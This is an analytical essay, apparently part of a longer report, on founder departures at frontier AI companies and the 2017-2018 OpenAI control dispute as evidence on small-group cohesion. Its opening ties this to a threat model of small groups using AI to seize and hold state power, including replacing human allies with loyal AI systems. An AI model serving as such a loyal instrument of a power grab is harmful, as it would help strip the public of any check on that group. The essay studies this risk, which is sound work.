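# Internal splits at frontier AI companies as evidence on small-group cohesion

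## What a split is and what it could show about small groups

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI models, or set out to build them. There are only a handful, and most began with a dozen founders or fewer. Since 2017, leaders of these companies have fought over who should be in charge, and several times a few of them have left and started a rival. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back in the job five days later.

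*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a very small group could use AI to seize a state and perhaps hold on to it indefinitely. How long such a group lasted would depend partly on whether its members stayed together, and nobody has yet seen a small group control AI that powerful. The leading AI companies are about the closest comparison available, because a few people who expect the technology to matter enormously have to decide together what to do with it. If they keep splitting, perhaps a group with far more power would too, which is part of why these splits are of interest. Such a split might not be good news, because one member could push out all the others and leave power in fewer hands. Forethought expects AI to make this easier, since a ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems.

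### The companies and their founders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, came from the payments company Stripe (Fortune, 2015). The co-chairs were Altman, from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) listed seven more founding members, all engineers or scientists, and said it hoped to become an institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest once human-level AI came within reach. Such AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

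Google DeepMind is older. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its Google Brain laboratory. It is the only one of the six companies here that has been part of a large public corporation for most of its history.

A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. Dina (2026) names seven co-founders in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Christopher calls them a "breakaway faction" in *AI company Anthropic files to list shares, heating up race with OpenAI*. Anthropic is the clearest example of a breakaway company, meaning a rival founded by people who left an existing company together or in quick succession.

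Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Several had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, according to The Decoder (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

Former OpenAI executives also run the two youngest companies. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had also worked at OpenAI. Both companies were well funded. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in late 2024 and that Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in its first round.

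The six companies provide much less evidence than six independent cases would, because the same people helped start several of them. Musk and Sutskever each helped found two, and OpenAI's founders or former staff helped start four. Anything peculiar about Musk or about OpenAI's early years will therefore show up in more than one case.

### What cohesion is

Social psychologists have studied cohesion since the middle of the last century without agreeing on a definition. The usual starting point is Leon Festinger's 1950 definition, the sum of the forces that act on members to stay in a group. Later writers divided cohesion into types. *Social cohesion* is members liking one another; UC San Diego's *Social Cohesion* gives Robert MacCoun's definition, which refers to bonds of "friendship, liking, caring, and closeness". *Task cohesion* is attraction to a group because of a shared commitment to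 its work, a definition UC San Diego's *Task Cohesion* takes from van Vianen and De Dreu. *Exploring employees’ beliefs regarding the potential benefits of virtual worlds* cites a review by Salas and colleagues, who advised researchers to measure at least these two types separately.

Mullen and Copper (1995), in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, pooled 49 studies and found a small but statistically significant link between a group's cohesion and its performance. The link came mainly from commitment to the task, and members' liking for each other and pride in the group added little. Founders who strongly dislike each other may therefore still run a company well.

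In studies that measured the same groups repeatedly, the stronger effect seemed to run from performance to cohesion, with groups becoming cohesive after they did well. This makes it harder to learn about cohesion from AI companies. A company may keep its founders because its models sell, and its calm in good years would then be a poor guide to how the same people would behave in a crisis.

The cohesion that matters for these companies is a group's ability both to keep its members and to keep acting together on decisions that divide them, such as whether to release a model, whose money to take, or who should be chief executive. A leading group has to make such decisions, so whether its members stay or like one another doesn't quite capture what it needs.

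Suppose six founders share control of a company and any decision needs four votes. They split three against three over releasing a new model. Nobody resigns, because each of them owns a fortune in shares and doesn't want to leave the decision to the other side. A year later, all six are still there and the model is still unreleased. Now suppose instead that two of the six object, lose the vote and quit, and the remaining four release the model the next morning. Judged by departures alone, the deadlocked group would seem more cohesive, even though it can't agree on an important decision.

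Cohesion probably affects cooperation largely through what members expect of one another. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* describes earlier research in which cohesive teams cooperated more, chiefly because members believed that the others would cooperate too. If a founder no longer trusts the winners of a vote to behave decently next time, she has more reason to fight to the end over this one, and she may resist decisions that she would otherwise have let pass.

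A *split* is a lasting break in a leading group, through departure, expulsion or the founding of a rival, that disagreement caused at least in part. The relevant group is the *controlling group*, the few people whose agreement decides what a company does with its AI. A list of founders is only a rough guide to who is in it, as Anthropic's case shows. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the company says that its seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but Dina reported that he will have no say in how that share votes. If he resigned, some journalists would count a lost founder, but the group holding the share would not change.

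Even that share does not amount to full *formal control*, the legal power to appoint and dismiss leaders, because a separate trust generally has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. Formal control also differs from the practical ability to make people comply, which OpenAI's directors lacked when they used their formal control to dismiss Altman.

### Four ways to leave

Fortune (2026) reported in February that six of xAI's twelve founding members had left. The figure is correct, but they left in different circumstances. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin started a venture capital firm, and Greg Yang was ill. Only some departures are evidence of a split, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of departure.

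A resignation over a disagreement is the plainest evidence that a group could not settle something. When Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. (He was at Anthropic within weeks, so even this example is not perfectly clean.)

An expulsion is also a break, but it shows that the people who did the expelling managed to act together. If the group carries on after removing a member, it has lost some cohesion but still has some. Altman's dismissal is a strange case because it was reversed.

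Someone who leaves for a rival may not have quarrelled with their colleagues. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines Lab for Meta, and Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, when Meta was reportedly offering packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Such departures are good evidence of the price of talent, but they count towards a split only if there is separate evidence of disagreement.

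People also leave for private reasons. Yang stepped down from xAI in January 2026 after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, and stayed on as an informal adviser. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quotes his post, in which he said he had not noticed the symptoms until he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI". The pace of work may have played a part, but his departure doesn't count as a split because overwork isn't a disagreement.

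A real case can fit more than one of these categories. In January 2026 Zoph left Thinking Machines Lab and joined OpenAI on the same day. Murati announced that her company had "parted ways" with him, while Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that the move had been in the works for several weeks. Both statements are in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). According to press reports relayed by Kahn and Goldman, Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo reportedly told hers that he had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. The case could be an expulsion, a hire by a rival, or one that led to the other, and both companies had an interest in their own version.

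Public farewells are weak evidence of why someone left. When Tony Wu left xAI in February 2026, weeks after a scandal over deepfake nudes made with the company's tools, The Decoder judged that the scandal had probably played no part, since Wu thanked Musk warmly in his farewell post. That may be right, but a departing founder who still owns shares has little to gain from criticizing the company, and the post would probably have been much the same whether or not the scandal played a part. Sworn testimony and private messages from the time deserve far more weight.

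### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Control of AI may itself strain a group. Founders who think AGI is coming also tend to think that whoever directs it will have extraordinary power, and final authority is hard to divide the way shares are. A promise to share control later doesn't solve this, because the partner who made it may by then be strong enough to break it, and everyone can see that in advance. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. If it is what breaks these groups, private papers should show founders arguing over who would control AGI, some founders should leave even when leaving hurts their own interests, and the quarrels should get worse as the models improve. Equally rich start-ups in other fields should have less of this trouble. What founders say afterwards is weaker evidence, because they may look better if they say they quarreled about the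 fate of humanity rather than job titles.

Founders of ordinary companies also fall out over credit, strategy, workload or a difficult boss, and splits at AI companies may have no other causes. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman of frustration inside Thinking Machines Lab about the direction of its products, a complaint that could arise at any software company. If so, AI companies should lose founders about as fast as other start-ups of the same age and size, and advances in the models should not affect the rate.

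The remaining possibility is that founders lost little by leaving and were paid well to do it. This depends on a founder's *outside option*, which is what he or she would get by leaving, in money, position and the chance to pursue the mission. The same former researcher thought the departures from Thinking Machines Lab "have more to do with money than otherwise". Large technology companies could offer cash, and shares that could be turned into cash within months, while a young company could offer only a stake that might one day be worth billions. If outside options explain most of the exits, the exits should follow offers and cluster when a rival is buying talent. Many should happen with no earlier quarrel on record. They should also largely stop when founders would lose a lot by leaving, even among people who disagree.

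Explaining departures by people's outside options fits every case if the mission counts as part of the option. Wojciech Zaremba turned down offers of two to three times his market value to help found OpenAI, and one could say that the mission was worth the difference to him. To keep the explanation testable, the outside option has to include only money and position, not mission. A founder who gives up a fortune over a principle is then evidence against the explanation.

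All three could be partly true. Disagreement gives people a reason to split, and how easily they can leave affects the form the split takes. People resign if leaving is easy, but if they can't leave, the same dispute may end in deadlock, expulsion or surrender. Someone who left a group that controlled very powerful AI would give up their share of that control, and might have no rival to join. So if the splits so far happened mostly because leaving was easy, they are weak evidence about such a group. If the strain comes from control, it may be greater in such a group than in today's companies.

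Much of the argument over xAI is about whether its co-founders' departures were unusual for a start-up. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) records that every co-founder except Musk had left by May 2026. Musk said the company "was not built right first time around" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026), which sounds like ordinary start-up trouble. But The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) says the departures "are not ordinary startup attrition". Nobody can settle this without knowing how often founders leave ordinary start-ups.

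## How many founders left, and how that compares with ordinary start-ups

Eight well-known AI companies had 48 founders between them, counting a person twice if he helped found two. By early December 2026, 27 had left. The eight include Mistral and Inflection. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in 2023. Suleyman started Inflection in 2022, soon after leaving Google, with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman.

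| Company | Founded | Founders | Still there, December 2026 | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | November 2010 | 3 | 2 | Suleyman, late 2019 (to a post at Google, which he left in January 2022) |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11 | 3 | Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung, Trevor Blackwell, Durk Kingma and Musk, by the end of 2018; Andrej Karpathy, 2017, and again in February 2024 after a year back; Sutskever, May 2024; John Schulman, August 2024 |
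| Anthropic | January 2021 | 7 | 7 | None |
| Inflection | 2022 | 3 | 1 | Suleyman and Simonyan, March 2024 |
| Mistral | April 2023 | 3 | 3 | None |
| xAI | 2023 | 12 | 1 | Kosic, mid-2024; Christian Szegedy, February 2025; Babuschkin, August 2025; Yang, January 2026; Wu and Jimmy Ba, February 2026; Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang, by mid-March 2026; Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, March 2026 |
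| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 | 2 | Gross, June 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 6 | 2 | Tulloch, October 2025; Zoph and Metz, January 2026; Lilian Weng, July 2026 |

Three of OpenAI's eleven founders remain, the same number as two years ago. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman's exit left three, and Sherwood News named them as Altman, Zaremba and "technically" Brockman, who was on leave at the time but has since returned. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a current job for each of them. The latest change is at Thinking Machines Lab. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Weng stepped down on a Tuesday in July and that OpenAI confirmed her return the next day.

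Other entries are less certain. Legg at DeepMind, Levy at Safe Superintelligence and Mistral's three founders count as present only because no departure is known. Hoffman counts as present at Inflection because he kept his board seat, though he never worked there full time. The early OpenAI dates are approximate.

### Working out a departure rate

Anthropic is more than twice as old as Safe Superintelligence, so its founders have had far more time to leave. The usual way to allow for this is to divide the number of departures by the total time all the founders served, measured in founder-years (one founder serving for one year).

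For xAI, a reasonable starting point is July 2023, when Musk presented the team to the public. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) gives the months in which the first six founders left. Kosic served about 12 months, Szegedy 19, Babuschkin 25, Yang 30, and Wu and Ba 31 each. The Next Web reported that only Kroiss and Nordeen remained by mid-March 2026, and both were gone by the end of the month. The last five founders therefore served about 32 months each. The total is 308 months, or 25.7 founder-years, so the 11 departures amount to a rate of 0.43 per founder-year.

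If the rate had been steady at 0.43 departures per founder-year, the chance that a given founder would leave within twelve months would be 1 − e^(−0.43), or about 35%. This is lower than 43% because founders who leave in March are no longer around to leave in October. Counting from March 2023, when Musk registered the company, adds four months for each founder and lowers the rate to about 0.38. The calculation excludes Musk, since the question is how many of his co-founders left him.

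But the rate was far from steady. By the end of 2025, xAI had lost three founders in about 24 founder-years, or 0.12 per founder-year. That was close to OpenAI's rate over its whole history, which is 0.13 (eight founders in roughly 62 founder-years). In the first three months of 2026, xAI lost the other eight in little more than one founder-year, a rate of about 6. SpaceX bought xAI during those months, though the timing alone can't show that the purchase caused the exits.

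Anthropic's seven founders have each served about 5.9 years, or 41 founder-years in total, and none has left. Their true departure rate is presumably above zero, since a group can go a long time without losing anyone partly through luck. When no events have occurred in a period, dividing three by the length of the period gives a rough upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. If the founders decide independently of one another whether to leave, which is a big assumption, their true rate is probably below 3/41, or 0.07 departures per founder-year, about a sixth of xAI's rate.

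Thinking Machines Lab has lost founders at a higher rate than xAI. It has lost four in 7.6 founder-years, or 0.53 per founder-year, though with so few founders, one departure more or less would change the rate a lot.

### Founders who haven't left yet

Averaging how long founders lasted before they left makes a company look less stable than it is, because it leaves out the founders who stayed. The average at xAI is 28 months. At Thinking Machines Lab, it would cover the four founders who left but not Murati and Schulman, who stayed. Anthropic has no such average because none of its founders have left.

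A survival curve avoids the problem. It starts at 100% on the day of founding, and each time someone leaves, it falls by the share of founders still under observation who left. Founders who haven't left stay in the calculation for as long as they have been observed, then drop out without lowering the curve, so nobody has to guess how long they will eventually stay.

The nine founders of Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence can be combined in one survival curve, which estimates the share still at their company a given number of months after it started. One of the nine left in month 8, which lowered the curve to 89%. Two of the remaining eight left in month 11 (67%), one of six in month 12 (56%), and one of five in month 17 (44%). Murati and Schulman drop out of the calculation at month 22 because their company is only 22 months old, which leaves Sutskever and Levy. If Levy resigned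 in month 30, he would be one of only two people still under observation, so the curve would halve to 22%, even though three of the nine founders would still be in their jobs.

The late part of such a curve is always unreliable for this reason. Because hardly any AI companies are old, nearly all of their curve has the same problem.

### What happens at ordinary start-ups

The best-known numbers come from *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), in which Noam Wasserman of Harvard Business School analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders who had been chief executive had left the post. By the fourth year only 40% still held it, and fewer than a quarter led their company to a stock market listing. Four in five of those who gave up the post did so under pressure.

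Half in three years is a rate of about 0.23 a year, higher than OpenAI's and roughly half of xAI's. But the comparison is poor because Wasserman counted people who lost the top job. An ousted chief executive often stays on as chairman or head of technology, and a count of departures would not include them.

A fair comparison uses chief executives in both groups. Five of the eight AI companies had a founder as chief executive from the beginning and are more than three years old. After three years, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Musk and Arthur Mensch of Mistral were still in charge, and Suleyman had left Inflection. Four out of five is better than the half Wasserman found among ordinary start-ups, though if the true chance were one half, a result at least that good would still occur about one time in five. On this measure, AI companies look, if anything, steadier than ordinary start-ups. Most of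 the turnover has been among founders below the chief executive.

Research on the rest of the founding team is thinner, and it deals more with why founders leave than with how many do. Warren Boeker and Rushi Karichalil (2002), in *Entrepreneurial Transitions*, followed founders of young technology firms. Founders were more likely to leave as a firm got bigger, and less likely if they owned a larger share or sat on the board. They left most often from the slowest-growing and fastest-growing firms. Deniz Ucbasaran and colleagues (2003), in *Entrepreneurial Founder Teams*, studied private British firms and found more exits from teams whose members differed in how much experience they had starting businesses, and fewer from family firms.

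Wasserman's later work on almost 10,000 founders found that teams of friends were less stable than teams of former colleagues or even strangers. Each additional friendship within a team was associated with a rise of nearly 30% in the rate at which founders left. He attributes this to friends putting off awkward conversations about money and roles. No one would have predicted Anthropic's record from these findings, since two of its founders are brother and sister and several others knew each other well.

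### Whether AI companies stand out

Company age is the easier difference to adjust for. Six of the eight companies are at least three years old, and those six began with 39 founders. Nineteen of them (49%) left within three years of the founding, including Karpathy, who later returned to OpenAI for a year. Almost exactly the same share of the founders Wasserman studied had lost the chief executive's job when their companies were the same age.

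The two numbers match mostly by coincidence, since one counts people who left the company and the other counts people who lost a title. Leaving is the more drastic step, which suggests that AI founders leave somewhat faster than ordinary founders. But a co-founder with no special authority may be easier to lose than a chief executive. A proper comparison would need the share of all co-founders at comparably rich start-ups who are gone after three years, and neither Wasserman's figures nor the two studies of founding teams include it.

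The effect of growth is harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown about as fast as any company ever has, so Boeker and Karichalil's pattern would predict many departures from both. OpenAI fits that prediction, but Anthropic doesn't. xAI could count as either a fast-growing or a slow-growing company. It was worth $250 billion when SpaceX bought it, but The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) describes it as generating almost no revenue on its own. Because the pattern predicts exits under both fast and slow growth, xAI's exits are a weak test of it.

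Differences in pay also complicate the comparison. Rivals did not bid for the founders in Wasserman's sample on anything like the scale of Meta's recent offers. Even if AI founders do leave faster, the comparison can't separate the effect of the strain of controlling AI from the effect of high pay offers. Equally sought-after founders in another field would be a better comparison group, but there may not be one.

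xAI and Thinking Machines Lab have lost founders faster than ordinary start-ups probably do. OpenAI's long-run rate looks ordinary, and Anthropic has lost unusually few. No single rate of founder departures seems typical of AI companies.

### Where the counts mislead

Companies decide for themselves whom to call a founder, and not always consistently. Anthropic called Ben Mann a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office on 14 October 2026. Twelve days later, it said in a footnote on page 248 of its share filing that the word "co-founders" elsewhere in the document did not include him. Dina notes that Dario Amodei said in 2024 that there were seven co-founders. Mann still works at Anthropic, so the share of founders who have left is zero for now, whether or not he is counted.

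The share of founders who have left Thinking Machines Lab depends heavily on who counts as a founder. Some accounts treat Murati as the sole founder, so by their count none have left. The press generally names six founders, four of whom left within a year and a half. OpenAI's list of eleven is also a little arbitrary, since it includes the two co-chairs. Without them, two of the other nine founders are still at the company.

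A worse problem is that founders are often the wrong people to count. None of the seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic was among OpenAI's eleven founders, so OpenAI's row in the table omits the largest split in the company's history. It also omits the departures of Murati, the research chief Bob McGrew and Zoph, who all announced on the same day in September 2024 that they were leaving. Murati had more say over what OpenAI did than most of the eleven founders. A count of founders also leaves out xAI's general counsel, finance chief and head of product engineering, who all left in the year before February 2026, according to Nolan.

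Larger founding teams also have departures to report more often. If every founder has a 12% chance of leaving in a given year, a team of two will lose at least one founder in about 23% of years, and a team of eleven in about 75%. Most start-ups have two or three founders, while OpenAI had eleven and xAI had twelve, which partly explains why these two always seem to be losing founders.

Departures cluster within companies, and this weakens the statistics more than any other problem here. Ba resigned within a day of Wu, and Zoph and Metz left together. Among the six companies that have reached three years, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral had lost no founders by that age, while OpenAI, Inflection and xAI had each lost more than half. If each founder had independently had a 49% chance of leaving, the chance of all 13 founders of DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral staying would be about one in 6,000.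 Even allowing for the fact that those three were picked in hindsight, independence is not believable. Whatever makes founders stay or go acts on whole companies at once, so the effective sample size is closer to six or eight companies than to 48 founders.

This makes Anthropic's figure much less precise. The upper limit of 0.07 came from treating its record as 41 separate founder-years. If the seven founders would all stay or all leave together, there are only 5.9 independent years of evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 0.5, which is higher than xAI's rate. The right limit is presumably somewhere between the two. Anthropic's founders are very likely more stable than xAI's were, but the count alone doesn't prove it, and xAI's record up to the end of 2025 is a reason for caution.

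The 48 founding places in the table belong to 44 people, because Musk, Sutskever, Schulman and Suleyman each appear twice. All four left the first company they helped found. Musk, Sutskever and Schulman have so far stayed at the second, and Musk and Sutskever run theirs. A founder can evidently leave one company and outlast his co-founders at another, so the departures are not a measure of how quarrelsome these people are.

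Finally, these eight companies are on the list because they are well known, and a public split between founders can make a company well known. A small AI company whose three founders have worked together uneventfully for years is unlikely to attract articles or appear in a list like this one. The selection may therefore overstate the departure rate, but it also leaves out Adept and Character.AI, two other American AI start-ups that lost leading founders to Amazon and Google in 2024. Including them would raise the rate.

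## The dispute over who would control OpenAI, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI's first split was over who would own and run a new for-profit OpenAI. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever tried to agree on this in August and September 2017 but failed, and Musk left the following February. Many of their emails and text messages are now public, along with parts of Brockman's journal and three weeks of trial testimony. Unlike departure counts, these records can help show why the founders fell out.

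Much of this material became public because of the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, so the two sides chose what to show with a case to win. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. In the fuller call notes, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he was asking how to turn the non-profit into an essentially philanthropic company. In its own summaries, OpenAI also leaves things out. It accuses him of demanding "absolute control", but he wrote in the email about the board that his initial control would "change quickly". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the court's release with OpenAI's posts in date order, which makes either side's excerpts easier to read in context.

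### Why the founders wanted a company

The founders had concluded that donations would not pay for enough computers. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought the computing power might be available in as little as four years and the right algorithm two to four years after that. OpenAI then had 55 staff and 600 specialised chips for training AI, and he wanted 5,000 chips as soon as possible.

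Musk had doubted the non-profit form from the beginning. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, he suggested an ordinary corporation with a non-profit alongside it. By July 2017 he was saying that a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any longer, according to a message Brockman sent to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others. Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

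### What each of them asked for

They discussed creating a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which they called a "B-corp" in their notes. The non-profit would continue in some form. On 15 September, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive, a job Altman also wanted. Zilis told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50% to 60%. By OpenAI's account, Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and had been burned in the past by not having full control. When they discussed succession, he reportedly mentioned his children controlling AGI. The others proposed equal shares, with perhaps more for anyone who put in cash, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to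 Greg Brockman*, an account of Brockman's testimony. Zilis said there were more than 20 versions of the plan. Brockman and Sutskever wanted Musk as a partner so much that they offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire.

Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever shortly after midnight on 13 September. He would appoint four directors and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three other seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The board would then grow to 12 people, or more likely 16, as investors and independent directors joined. With 16 directors, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that they should probably lose if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

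The weak point in this plan was the step from seven directors to 16. Adding a director would take the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an addition. Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, and preserved his four-to-three majority, for as long as he liked. The same rule applied to removing directors, so his appointees could also have protected one another's seats. His partners could have blocked newcomers too, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk may well have meant to share control, but these rules would have let him keep it if he changed his mind.

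### The "Honest Thoughts" email

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 19 September they were considering a final commitment, including a promise not to recruit colleagues away, when they decided they had made a mistake. The next afternoon Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman.

Their main objection was that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also said that he needed to be chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They therefore worried that he would keep control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, and saw no sense in building a company in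 which Musk could create one himself.

Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it.

They also wrote that they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgment during the talks, since his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. But they credited him with holding firm on the long-term control of AGI when the two of them had been ready to let it go. They blamed themselves for not pressing the question of control. The prospect of a financial return in two or three years had made their equity seem good enough.

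Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the same wording. Musk added that the terms they had discussed were no longer on offer. Altman replied in one line that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit, but he did not address their questions about the title.

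### The Tesla plan and Musk's exit

In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more seats on the non-profit's board, a promise from the two men not to quit for some time, and a ban on recruiting colleagues away. They never agreed. One of their worries was that Musk could still start a competitor without consequence.

Musk then argued that OpenAI should join Tesla, which could give it a budget of a billion dollars right away. The team did not want to work at Tesla. In his journal for 6 November, Brockman ranked a B-corp with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to do their own thing third. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". They discussed removing Musk from the board, but Sutskever felt this would be morally wrong, and they kept Musk on.

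In January 2018 Musk backed, then rejected, a plan to raise $10 billion by selling new crypto tokens. At the end of that month he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that either things would change and he would become much more involved, or he would reduce his involvement almost to nothing. On 20 February he said goodbye to the staff and told them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he estimated that OpenAI had a 0% chance of staying relevant without dramatic change.

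OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control in March 2019. OpenAI says it offered Musk shares several times and he declined.

### The two accounts in court

Musk says his partners took a charity from him. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, he alleged in his complaint that Altman "feigned altruism" to win his backing. Musk said he gave more than $44 million in cash over the first five years, and that OpenAI knew the money was for charitable use only. He also said that Altman and Brockman pressed him in 2017 and 2018 to accept a for-profit company.

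Brockman's journal gives this account some support. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they were running a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He expected that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. He thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him.

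OpenAI replies that everyone, including Musk, had agreed on a for-profit and that the talks failed because the others refused to give him full control. It says Musk and his staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred. OpenAI interprets the journal as showing two people deciding not to make a promise they might break.

Musk can't easily claim that he always opposed a for-profit, because he had one registered. But agreeing to a company he would run did not mean agreeing to one without him. Both accounts could be mostly true: Musk wanted control, and his partners were less than frank about what they would do if he didn't get it.

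Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in August (Fortune, 2025). In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to rule in its favour without a trial on four claims, including fraud. She sent the case to a jury in January 2026, writing that the evidence on the charitable trust claim was unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By April, the remaining claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026).

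On the witness stand, both sides kept to these accounts. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury "it's not OK to steal a charity". Altman testified that OpenAI was started partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. Brockman said much the same about control of OpenAI. The testimony fits the 2017 email but adds little to it, because Brockman and Musk each had good reason to remember the quarrel as a matter of principle. By then, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Musk owned a competitor.

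On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, and they did not have to decide why the 2017 talks failed.

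Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on an appeal. The trial did not cover his antitrust claims because the judge had put them on hold in April 2025 (Atkins 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). Those claims look unlikely to succeed. The judge said one lesson of the trial was that the industry has "a lot of competition", and Swift thought this remark would make the claims harder to prove (Swift 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

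### The commitment problem

Brockman and Sutskever feared a commitment problem, but they did not accuse Musk of lying about his intentions. The economist Myerson (2008) analysed this problem for political leaders in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them. Once he has won, keeping the promise would leave him with less, so he is tempted to break it. A leader who answers to nobody can therefore recruit only limited support. Even a leader who fully intends to keep his promise has this problem, because supporters can't see his intentions.

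A simple illustration, much simpler than Myerson's own model, shows when such a promise is believable. Suppose a leader and his allies are building something worth V, and he has promised the allies a share s of it. Breaking the promise saves him sV. If he cares only about his own gain, he keeps it only if breaking it would cost him at least sV. Suppose also that the allies would stop working if he cheated them, that their work produces a fraction k of V, and that he has nothing else to lose. Cheating them then costs him kV, so he keeps the promise only if

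s ≤ k.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and a leader has promised his allies 40% of it. If their work produces half of the value, cheating them would save him $40 billion but lose him $50 billion, so he pays. If the company later needs them for only a tenth of the value, cheating them would still save him $40 billion but lose him only $10 billion, so the most he could then credibly promise them is 10%.

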